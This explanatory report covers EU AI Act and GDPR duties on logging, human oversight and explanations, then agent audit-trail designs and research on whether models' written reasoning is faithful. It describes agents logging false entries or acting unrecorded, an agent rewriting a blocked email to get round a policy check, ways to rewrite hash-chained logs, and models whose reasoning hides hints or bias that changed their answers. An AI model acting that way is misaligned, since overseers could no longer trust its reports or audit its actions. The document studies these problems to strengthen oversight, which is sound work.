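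If EU or national lawmakers consider two separate checks disproportionate, they can also exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from this requirement. A private company might then need two people to confirm a match while the police need only one, even though a mistake by the police can lead to someone being wrongly detained.

### What the act leaves out

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever body uses them. If an intelligence service lent its facial recognition system to the Valencia police to investigate the robbery, the act would apply to that use because its purpose would be law enforcement.

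Much of the software used to detect financial crime is not classed as high-risk. Annex III includes credit scoring but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, which recital 58 repeats, and it does not list banks' monitoring for money laundering. Recital 59 excludes systems intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities, and for financial intelligence units' administrative analysis of information under anti-money-laundering law. Articles 12 and 14 would therefore not apply to a bank's agent that closes alerts, though the anti-money-laundering regulation has its own rules on automated decisions. Similar software would probably be high-risk if police used it to profile a suspect.

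The act might not have covered MiDAS or Robodebt either, despite the harm they did. Although Annex III includes AI systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written by people from the definition of AI. Dividing a year's income by 26 is a rule of that kind.

Annex III does not mention software that drafts police reports. A European version of Draft One would probably be high-risk only if the police also intended to use it for a listed purpose, such as evaluating the reliability of evidence.

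### The 2026 delay

The duties for uses listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. It delays the duties by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for AI in regulated products. It does not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 or the list in Annex III.

Systems already on the market get longer:

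| System | Start of the logging and oversight duties |
|---|---|
| Listed use, first marketed on or after 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, first marketed on or after 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or when its design changes significantly, if that is sooner |
| Other older system | Only when its design changes significantly |

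The act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). However, a police force that buys its system in November 2027 has until August 2030 to comply. A private company that never significantly changes its system may never have to comply.

Only the first unit of a given type and model has to predate the deadline. A supplier that sells one copy of its credit-scoring software in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies to banks for years without meeting the new requirements. The exemption will probably be shorter for products built on language models, because suppliers often replace the model, and a replacement could well count as a significant design change.

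The European Union said it delayed the rules because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that enforce the act. Starting on time would have made compliance more expensive than planned. A company that follows an official harmonised standard can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Without a standard, the company has to work out for itself what counts as an adequate log, and may have to rebuild the log when the standard is published.

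The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and a second draft, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, covers only logging. Both were still in development in December 2025, according to AESIA, and it is unclear whether either is now finished. VDE, a German engineering association, reports that the EU intends to harmonise EN 18229-1 under the act, which would give companies that follow it a presumption of compliance. The new deadlines are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again, unless the EU grants another delay.

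Critics object to the delay for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, companies will face the same excessive burden in 2027. Others object that people will meanwhile be subject to these systems' decisions without the protection they were promised.

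The argument about standards is convincing for requirements such as accuracy, where a company needs to know how to measure it and what level is enough. It is weaker for basic logs. The police do not need a European standard to record when they searched, in which database and who checked the match. The EU could have kept the original date for those items and postponed the rest. (European police already have to log their use of personal data under the Law Enforcement Directive, so they are not free of such duties in the meantime.)

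### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Vidal might ask the police to explain their decision under the European Commission's *Article 86*. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

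The right to an explanation applies even when a person made the final decision, so the police could not refuse an explanation merely because an officer had approved the arrest. But EU or national law can restrict the right, and governments will probably want to restrict it for some police investigations.

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. It is outside the part of the act that the EU postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The Austrian Sozialministerium's consumer manual *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) gave that date before the amendment. However, the provision that makes the listed uses high-risk is in the postponed part. The amended act also exempts operators of systems marketed before the new deadline, unless the design later changes significantly or the system is for public authorities. Probably very few people can use the right before December 2027, though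 a court might disagree.

Consumer groups have high hopes for Article 86. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. The research programme AlgoSoc has published a more sceptical view, that the right may have little practical effect because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already provides one. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not otherwise provide the same right.

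### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the decision rests on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved.

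The GDPR applies to fixed rules as well as AI, so it would cover an automated debt demand like Robodebt's, but it does not cover criminal investigations by the police. The Law Enforcement Directive restricts fully automated decisions by police, but the directive's right of access does not expressly include the logic behind such decisions. So for now, a customer refused a phone contract has a clearer right to an explanation than Vidal, who depends on his lawyer's access to the case file.

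In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it much harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to a person or another company. The case concerned SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. A woman who could not get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

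According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a loan if SCHUFA's score was too low. The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the refusal properly, because the lender would not have known how SCHUFA reached the score and SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker.

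The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, but a similar argument probably applies to an office whose staff almost always accept an AI system's recommendation. The CJEU did not set a percentage above which reliance becomes too strong.

### What an explanation must contain

In February 2025, the CJEU addressed what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her creditworthiness automatically. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case, her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand.

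According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation of how the company reached its decision about her, and the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge that decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The information has to relate to her case and may include how different data would have changed the result.

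For example, the agency could tell a customer that her score was low mainly because she had lived at her address for only four months, and that she would have passed if she had lived there for two years. If she has actually lived there for nine years, she knows to dispute the four-month figure.

To calculate such an example, the agency needs the data it used at the time and the same version of the scoring model. It can then change one figure and run the model again. This method is less reliable for a language model that reads a whole file, because the model may give different answers for the same file. The agency would have to run each version of the file many times and compare how often the customer passes.

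Austrian law generally denied people access to this information if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU rejected such a blanket rule, so a trade secret does not automatically defeat the customer's right to an explanation she can use. Stibbe's *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"* describes how courts and authorities can obtain the protected information, weigh the company's interests against the customer's rights, and decide how much she can see.

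A separate reform proposed by the European Commission in November 2025 would loosen Article 22 by letting a company rely on a fully automated decision that is necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made it. If this change becomes law, more companies may leave people out of such decisions. The proposal would not redefine "decision", so the SCHUFA ruling and the basic right to information about the logic would probably survive. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act does not change these GDPR rights.

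### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

A detailed log helps people challenge a decision, but it also contains their faces, names and movements. Data protection law requires organisations to delete personal data, or make it anonymous, once they no longer need it. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply if data protection law requires earlier deletion.

Six months could easily be too short for Vidal. If the police search for him in January 2028 and his trial starts in May 2029, a log kept for only the minimum period would have been deleted ten months before the trial. The police should keep the log longer, because the act requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose and the match may matter at trial. The entry in the police file will probably outlast the log, but the act does not specify how detailed that entry must be.

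False matches are harder to handle. If the two officers reject the match because Vidal was in hospital on the day of the robbery, he will want the police to delete anything that connects his face with the crime. But an auditor needs records of these cases to measure how often the software matches the wrong person.

The police could delete the still and Vidal's name, and keep the time, database, software version, confidence score and the officers' decision to reject the match. The auditor could then count false matches, but could not check whether the officers were right or whether the software makes more mistakes with dark-skinned people. The 2026 amendment allows providers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends.

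If a court refuses to authorise the search of the station footage, the police must delete the data but still document the search. The entry could read "Station footage searched on 14 January, authorisation refused on 15 January, data deleted on 15 January." An outsider could not tell from this entry whether the police had deleted everything, so the system should log the deletion too.

When someone disputes a decision, the law provides ways to keep data instead of deleting it. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, police must restrict the use of data rather than erase it if they need to keep it as evidence. The GDPR also lets people ask a company to keep data that they need for a legal claim. The phone customer can do this because she knows that the company refused her. But someone whom the software wrongly matched and the officers then ruled out may not learn of the search until the police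 have deleted the log.

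## How to record what an AI agent did

The AI Act leaves most providers to decide which of an AI agent's actions to log. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can post with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's status page listed the first version, from March 2026, as an individual draft. Version 01, dated 19 August, expires in February 2027 unless Sharif replaces it. The format is one author's proposal and not a standard, so a supplier who advertises compliance with it is not promising much.

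The draft's legal claims also need checking. It gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duties, but the EU had postponed them a few weeks earlier. Its compliance checklist applies four items to every high-risk system, though the act requires them only for facial recognition and similar systems. The draft is still a good example to work through because it is unusually specific about what a log entry should contain.

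### What each entry contains

Every entry has twelve mandatory fields:

| What a reviewer wants to know | Fields |
|---|---|
| Which entry, which task and when | Entry identifier, session identifier, time |
| Which software acted | Agent identifier, agent version |
| What it did, and with what result | Type of action, details, outcome |
| How well others can verify the agent's identity | Trust level, from L0 (no verification) to L4 |
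| Where the entry belongs in the order | Identifier and hash of the previous entry |
| Whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action | Phase |

The record gives the outcome as success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated (passed to a person or a more senior system). The language model's name is optional, although a reviewer will nearly always need it.

The phase matters because an entry written afterwards can't prove that a check came first. If an agent sends a letter and its software then writes "approved", the entry looks the same as one written before the letter went out. The draft therefore requires software to record refusals and escalations in advance. For high-risk systems, it also requires an entry before any action, such as a payment, that changes something outside the agent. In an advance entry, "success" means only that the agent had permission. In Sharif's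 example of a £500 transfer, the log records a success 10 milliseconds before the payment starts.

The draft forbids storing raw inputs and outputs in the log, to protect privacy. The log instead holds a hash of each one, a short code that a standard formula computes from the data. The draft uses SHA-256, which produces 64 characters for an input of any length. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash.

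An organisation that wants the text itself has to keep it in a separate system. If a bank keeps only the log, it can show that its agent read something at 09:02 but not what it read. Hashes also fail to hide data that someone can guess. If an agent's search was just an account number, an employee could hash every account number at the bank and look for a match, unless the software mixes a secret random number into each hash.

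### A log with five entries

Suppose the British bank from the first section uses an agent to review the file of a customer who has received large transfers from abroad. With invented names and details, a simplified log might read:

| Entry | Time | Who acted | For whom | What happened | Saved separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02:10 | Joan Pike, analyst | | Told the agent to review customer 5512's file and recommend whether to close the account | Full instruction |
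| 2 | 09:02:14 | Review agent 2.3 | Pike | Retrieved a year of payments | The payments as received |
| 3 | 09:02:31 | Review agent 2.3 | Pike | Looked up the sender, Norvale SA, in a company register, which listed it as dissolved | The register page |
| 4 | 09:03:05 | Review agent 2.3 | Pike | Recommended closure because the sender no longer exists | Prompt, answer, model version |
| 5 | 11:47:52 | Colin Reeve, manager | | Approved the closure | What Reeve saw on his screen |

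Sharif's format would need about nine entries for the same review, because it records each search and its result separately, along with the hand-over to Reeve and the end of the session. It has no entry type for a person's approval. An agent can log that it escalated a decision, and an optional field identifies anyone who intervened, preferably by role or pseudonym. The log would therefore show little about a manager who simply agreed, and the bank would need its own list to match pseudonyms to staff.

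*AGENTSAFE*, a proposal for governing agents (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), includes a log of whether the reviewer approved, modified or denied each escalated action. An organisation can use this log to calculate how often its staff overrule the agent.

The approval system should write entry 5 itself, after Reeve has logged in. If the agent writes it, the agent could misread an email and record an approval that Reeve never gave. Sharif allows an agent to keep its own log at the two lowest trust levels. Above those, he says a separate component should keep the log, such as a gateway that the agent's requests pass through. He argues that such a component has "no incentive to omit or alter records", which is too optimistic if the same bank runs both the component and the agent. A gateway also misses anything the agent does by another route.

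### Shared accounts and sub-agents

The payments database's own log could confirm entry 2. But many organisations give their software a shared service account, a login that belongs to no particular person. Suppose the review agent, a reporting program and two engineers all use an account called "svc-review". The database log shows that svc-review opened customer 5512's file at 09:02:14 and again at 09:40. The agent's log records only the first visit. If the customer's payments then appear in a newspaper, the bank cannot tell from either log who made the second visit.

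To avoid this, the bank can give each agent its own identity and a short-lived credential that allows only what the task requires and includes the name of the person who assigned the task. The database log would then show "review agent 2.3, for Joan Pike". Some agents already identify themselves outside their own organisation. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that sites can check that the agent sent them.

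Agents also delegate to other agents. For example, the review agent might hand the company search to a register agent that exists for four seconds. Sharif's delegation entry records the receiving agent's identity and trust level and a hash of the task. It can also list restrictions and a time limit. When an agent splits its work into parallel paths, each path gets its own session, which the delegation entry must identify.

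However, the links run only one way, because the sub-agent's log does not have to identify the session that started it or the person at the top of the chain. A reviewer who finds a strange search in the register agent's log would have to go through other agents' logs to trace it back to Pike. The format allows the bank to fix this by copying her name and the original session identifier into every entry further down the chain.

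A complete chain of delegation shows who authorised the search, but not who is to blame for the result. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that recent work on delegation covers who may act, while tracing who caused an outcome across several agents remains largely unsolved. Pike asked for a review, the review agent chose to search the register, and the register agent picked a company. If the register agent belongs to a supplier, the bank may hold only part of the audit trail, so the bank and the supplier must agree on common identifiers beforehand.

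### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A tamper-evident log is built so that a later change to an entry can be detected. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ r(i))

Here r(i) is the text of entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). The hash of entry 3 is therefore H(h(2) ‖ r(3)), and the hash of entry 4 depends on that result.

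Suppose the customer complains, and an employee discovers that the transfers came from Norvale Trading SA, a healthy company with a similar name. To make the search look correct, he changes the name in entry 3. A checker then recomputes the chain from the beginning (these hashes are invented and cut to four characters):

| Entry | Hash saved at the time | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
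| 1 | 4be1 | 4be1 |
| 2 | 90c7 | 90c7 |
| 3 | d25a | 1f83 |
| 4 | 7a0e | c6b9 |
| 5 | e318 | 582d |

The mismatch begins at entry 3, so the checker knows where to look. If the employee also replaces the saved hash of entry 3 with 1f83, the mismatch moves to entry 4. Deleting entry 3 or swapping it with another would break the chain too. The checker learns that someone changed the log, but needs a backup to recover the original entry.

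In Sharif's version, each entry stores a hash of the whole previous entry, including the hash inside it, which has much the same effect. No hash covers the last entry, because no entry follows it. The draft also prescribes one exact way to write out an entry before hashing it, because the same fields in a different order would give a different hash.

Data protection law can require an organisation to delete part of a log, and the deletion also breaks the chain. Sharif's solution is a "tombstone", a note that replaces the deleted entry and keeps its original hash so that checkers can accept the gap. An employee could abuse this by replacing an embarrassing entry with a tombstone that cites privacy law, so a reviewer should ask for the deletion request behind each tombstone. Keeping personal data out of the chain from the start is safer. The bank can then delete the saved payments and leave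 the log intact.

### What the chain fails to detect

The employee could hide the edit if he controlled the whole log. He would change entry 3, then recompute and replace the hashes of entries 3, 4 and 5. Sharif estimates that each hash takes about a hundredth of a millisecond to compute. The new chain would be consistent, so a checker who had never seen the old one would find nothing wrong. Digital signatures prevent this when the person editing the log doesn't have the signing key, but if the bank holds the key, it can sign the new version too.

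He could also cut entries off the end. If he deletes entry 5, the first four still form a valid chain, and Reeve's approval disappears. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) says that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log. Replaying does reveal an entry missing from the middle, but a checker needs other evidence of the log's length to notice a missing end. Sharif's format closes each session with an entry that includes the number of entries. If that closing entry is missing too, the log looks as if the agent crashed.

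A hash chain also preserves false entries. If the agent logged a register search it never made, the hash would make later changes to that entry detectable, but not the original falsehood. The same applies to the agent's logged reasoning, which may not be truthful, and to the confidence score that Sharif's format lets an agent attach to its decisions. If the agent took an action without recording it, there would be no gap in the chain to reveal the omission.

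### Anchors and Merkle trees

An organisation can make its log much harder to rewrite by regularly giving the latest hash to an outsider, which is called anchoring. Suppose the bank sends h(5) to a timestamping service that evening, and the service signs it with the date and time. The service receives only the 64-character hash, not customer data. If the employee rewrites entry 3 the next day and recomputes everything after it, the new h(5) will not match the one the service signed. Anchoring also reveals if the log's last entries are missing, provided they were in it when the bank sent the hash.

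The employee can still rewrite anything since the last anchor. Sharif estimates that a timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds per entry, so he recommends timestamping entries in batches. He also suggests having a compliance team or an outside auditor keep a second copy that nobody can edit, and comparing the two copies hourly or daily. An outside auditor is the better choice, because a compliance team reports to the same management as everyone else. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring agents' logs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers hold.

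A dishonest bank could anchor two versions of the day's log and later present the more convenient one. The outsider should therefore accept only one sequence of hashes for each log and let reviewers see every hash.

When a customer complains, the bank may need to prove that her entry belongs to a log of a million entries with a known final hash. With a plain chain, it would have to show the ombudsman every later entry, most of them about other people. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. For a log of eight entries, the bank hashes each entry, joins the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats this to get two hashes and then one, called the root, which it anchors.

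To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the bank shows the ombudsman entry 3 and three hashes: one each for entry 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. The ombudsman hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4 to get the hash of the pair 3–4. She combines that with the hash of 1–2 to get the hash of entries 1–4, then combines that with the hash of 5–8 to get the root. If this root matches the anchored one, entry 3 was in the log when the bank anchored the root.

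Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries (about 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The ombudsman learns nothing about the other customers, but cannot tell whether the bank has shown every entry about this one. The bank could number the entries within each customer's file, so that a missing number would reveal a withheld entry.

### Following an error through the record

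If an AI agent's search returns a wrong result, a log in time order does not show which later steps depended on it. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) records these dependencies by extending PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing where data came from. PROV links pieces of data, the activities that used or produced them, and the people or software responsible. The extension adds AI agents and their tools, prompts, model calls and responses.

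In the bank's case, a reviewer could follow the links from the recommendation back through the model's answer and the prompt to the register page for the wrong company, then forward from that page to every other recommendation that used it. PROV-AGENT's links and a chain of hashes work best together, because the links do not by themselves protect the data from edits and the hashes would not make either search easier.

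Souza and colleagues designed their system around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. A language model chooses the settings for each layer, and each choice influences the next, so one error can spread through the whole part. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was not finished, so they used a workflow that imitates it to show that the system can answer five kinds of question, such as where an error came from and what it affected. They give no figures for cost or completeness. The system's links show only that the model received a page, not whether the page changed its answer.

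Ojewale and colleagues concentrate on the period before the agent opens a customer's file. Their audit trail records how an organisation chose, adapted, tested and deployed a model, and who approved each stage. Approvals and exceptions to the usual rules have their own entries, which give the responsible person, the reason and any conditions. An organisation can also require an approval entry before any deployment entry and use software to check for it. For customer 5512, the trail would show who allowed version 2.3 of the agent to review files. They also built a small open-source version of the trail and describe its overhead as modest, but do not report measurements. They acknowledge that a trail can prove the order of events without proving that one caused another.

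### Cost and completeness

Nian and colleagues start from what an auditor has to determine: what the agent did, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. For a rule such as "no closure without a manager's approval", a check can find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log doesn't contain enough evidence to tell. If the log has no field for approvals, the evidence will always be insufficient, however many entries there are. An organisation should therefore write down its rules before it designs the log.

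They also warn about missing context. Suppose an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the sent email, the message looks routine. An auditor who could see the blocked attempt would ask whether the agent had fixed the problem or found a way around the check.

Such steps add too little delay to justify leaving them out. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that intercepts each of an agent's tool calls, checks it against the rules and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median, twenty tool calls would add about a sixth of a second in total, whereas a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared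 set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. Its records were less useful for assigning responsibility, because they identified the agent that made each call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

The log also needs little storage. Sharif estimates that an agent writing 10,000 entries a day would fill 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes in a year. The estimate excludes the saved documents and answers, which could easily take up much more space than the log.

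There is less evidence on whether agents' logs are complete. Nian and colleagues propose measuring the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and the share of necessary details recorded for each one. A log that records a database search but omits the search terms and the result would score well on the first measure but badly on the second. Their scan of six well-known open-source agent projects found 617 security problems. This is a bad sign, because software that accepts unchecked input is unlikely to produce reliable records. But the count doesn't measure how many actions the logs missed.

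Nian and colleagues also describe a way to recover some information when the logs are gone. Each agent hides a statistical pattern in the text it generates, and an auditor with the right key can use the pattern to identify which agent wrote each passage. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed all the agents' identifiers, it attributed 21 to 24 per cent correctly, compared with at most about 4 per cent for other methods. The method cannot replace a log because it cannot recover a search or an approval that left no text.

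### Why a rerun may give a different answer

If the bank had no log, running the agent on customer 5512's file again might not show what it did the first time. Since then, the supplier may have replaced the model, the bank may have rewritten the agent's instructions, and the register may have corrected its entry for Norvale SA.

The answer can vary even with the same model, instructions and data. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software always choose the most probable token, which should give the same text every time.

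Running an AI model again on the same input often doesn't produce the same output, as *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, showed in September 2025. The study got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs, according to a 2026 account by the software supplier Morph, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

The main cause is that a server processes each request in a batch with other people's requests. Willison (2025), a blogger who covered the study, quotes its conclusion that batch sizes vary with the load on the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add up numbers. Computers round as they go, so the order affects the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits rounds 100 plus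 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101.

A difference this small matters when two tokens are almost equally probable. The model may then choose "dissolved" in one run and "inactive" in another, and the rest of its text builds on that word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a paper from the NeurIPS machine learning conference, found that the number and version of the chips also change the answers. The effect was especially strong in models that reason at length before they answer, because an early difference can change all the reasoning that follows.

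Many of the 80 outputs may differ only in wording, so they may not represent 80 different decisions. But a reviewer can't assume that a rerun will reproduce the sentence Reeve approved.

Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the calculation independent of the batch size, and the runs in the study all matched after this change. The change slows the model down. A discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, cites a task that took 42 seconds instead of 26, while Morph puts the slowdown at about 34 per cent. LMSYS has added a similar mode to SGLang, its software for running language models. A bank can switch this on if it runs its own model, but depends on its supplier if it rents one. No setting can restore a model that the supplier has deleted or the earlier version of a web page that has changed.

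### What to save during the run

The bank therefore has to save the evidence while the agent works. For each model call, it needs the complete prompt, including any standing instructions and documents the software added, and the complete answer. It also needs every search result as the agent received it, the versions of the model, agent and tools, the settings, and the rules in force that day. For the approval, it should save what Reeve was shown, because he may have seen only a two-line summary.

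The bank should store this material outside the log and record its hashes in the log. When the customer complains, a reviewer can hash the saved register page and compare the result with entry 3 to confirm that it is the page the agent logged at 09:02:31. The page gives Norvale SA's address in one city, but the payments came from a company in another, so the reviewer can find the mistake without running any model. The bank should keep both the page and the log for as long as anyone can challenge the closure.

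If the evidence has been saved, a reviewer can test whether the mistaken search caused the closure. The reviewer could run the same model 100 times on the original file, and then 100 times with the correct company's page in place of the wrong one. If the model recommends closure 95 times with the wrong page and twice with the right one, the mistaken search almost certainly caused the closure. If it recommends closure about 60 times either way, the search made little difference, and the customer lost her account partly by chance.

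## Experiments on AI explanations and human review

A bank that saves everything from an agent's run can show what the agent wrote and who approved it. If the bank uses that record to explain the decision to close the account, it assumes that the model's written reasoning gives its actual reasons for the recommendation, and that the manager's approval reflects his own judgment. Researchers have tested both assumptions and found that neither holds reliably.

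Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. It reads like an explanation, and even specialists often treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model.

### The hint experiment

Nobody can look up a model's real reasons, so researchers plant one and check whether the model reports it:

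1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it answers B.
2. They ask again and add a hint that points to another answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, they infer that the hint changed its answer. (A few answers would have changed anyway, because models vary from run to run.)
4. They read the reasoning to see whether it mentions the professor.

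If the reasoning argues for C on the merits and omits the professor, it misleads the reader about why the answer changed.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's account in *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that suggested answers influenced models whose reasoning did not mention them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint on exam questions from many subjects and on graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not a sign of candour. Models may also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, according to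 a 2026 finding cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026).

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and was only weakly related to model size.

Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9 per cent, and a claim that they had given the same answer before 35.5 per cent. This is a problem for offices, where an agent is more likely to come across a senior colleague's opinion or an earlier decision on the same customer than a stolen answer key.

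These rates are rough. Young measured 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Chen's figure, probably because Young used blunter hints and a looser test for acknowledgement. Scoring the same answers a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. The experiments therefore show that omissions are common, but not how common they would be in a particular bank.

A cruder keyword count by Young found mentions of the hints in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. An organisation such as a bank would lose most of these mentions if it saved only the final answers.

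### Influences from documents and tools

An agent usually finds its material in emails, databases and web pages rather than in the user's question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects what a model's reasoning records. In one scenario, the model is asked for its view on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees and is given information about the user's politics. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those politics.

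All 15 models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as an email chain, than when a summary stated it. Instructing the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between messages and tools for seven of them, though in some cases only because they disclosed the user's message less often.

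Suppose the bank's agent retrieves an old email in which an analyst called the customer "dodgy". The email might influence the recommendation without appearing in the model's written reasoning. The log would show that the agent had retrieved it, so a reviewer should read what went into the prompt rather than rely on the model's explanation.

### Identical finances, different loan decisions

Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found them on unaltered standard test questions. The most relevant evidence for decision records comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026). Their software generates pairs of loan, job or university applications that differ in one attribute, and compares the decisions.

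In one pair of applications, the applicants' finances were the same, but one application included a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one applicant, giving the ratio of debt to income as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 invented applications, membership of a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. Where religion changed the decision, the responses cited it only 12.4 per cent of the time. In the hiring test, several of the seven models favoured women, or candidates whose names suggested they were Black, by about 3 to 5 points.

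These effects are small, the applications were synthetic, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But a lender could not have found the effects by reading its files one at a time, because each letter contains an accurate ratio and a reasonable assessment of it.

### When written reasoning is reliable

An omission does not prove that the rest of the reasoning is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a short text cannot describe everything in a huge parallel calculation, so the hint experiments may be detecting incomplete explanations. The paper's 2026 version reports that models mention hints much more often when allowed to write more, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings. It also reports that a hint can affect the answer through the written steps even when the text never mentions it.

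METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gives a better reason for optimism. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares written reasoning to a scratchpad. If a model cannot do a task without writing down intermediate steps, a reader can see those steps. METR gave models mathematics problems that they could not solve, together with clues to the answers, some of which were themselves puzzles. In 21,272 runs where the model needed to write to use the clue, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. A second AI model that read only the problem, reasoning and answer detected clue use 99.3 per cent of the time, and correctly found no clue use in 96.2 per cent of the runs without a clue.

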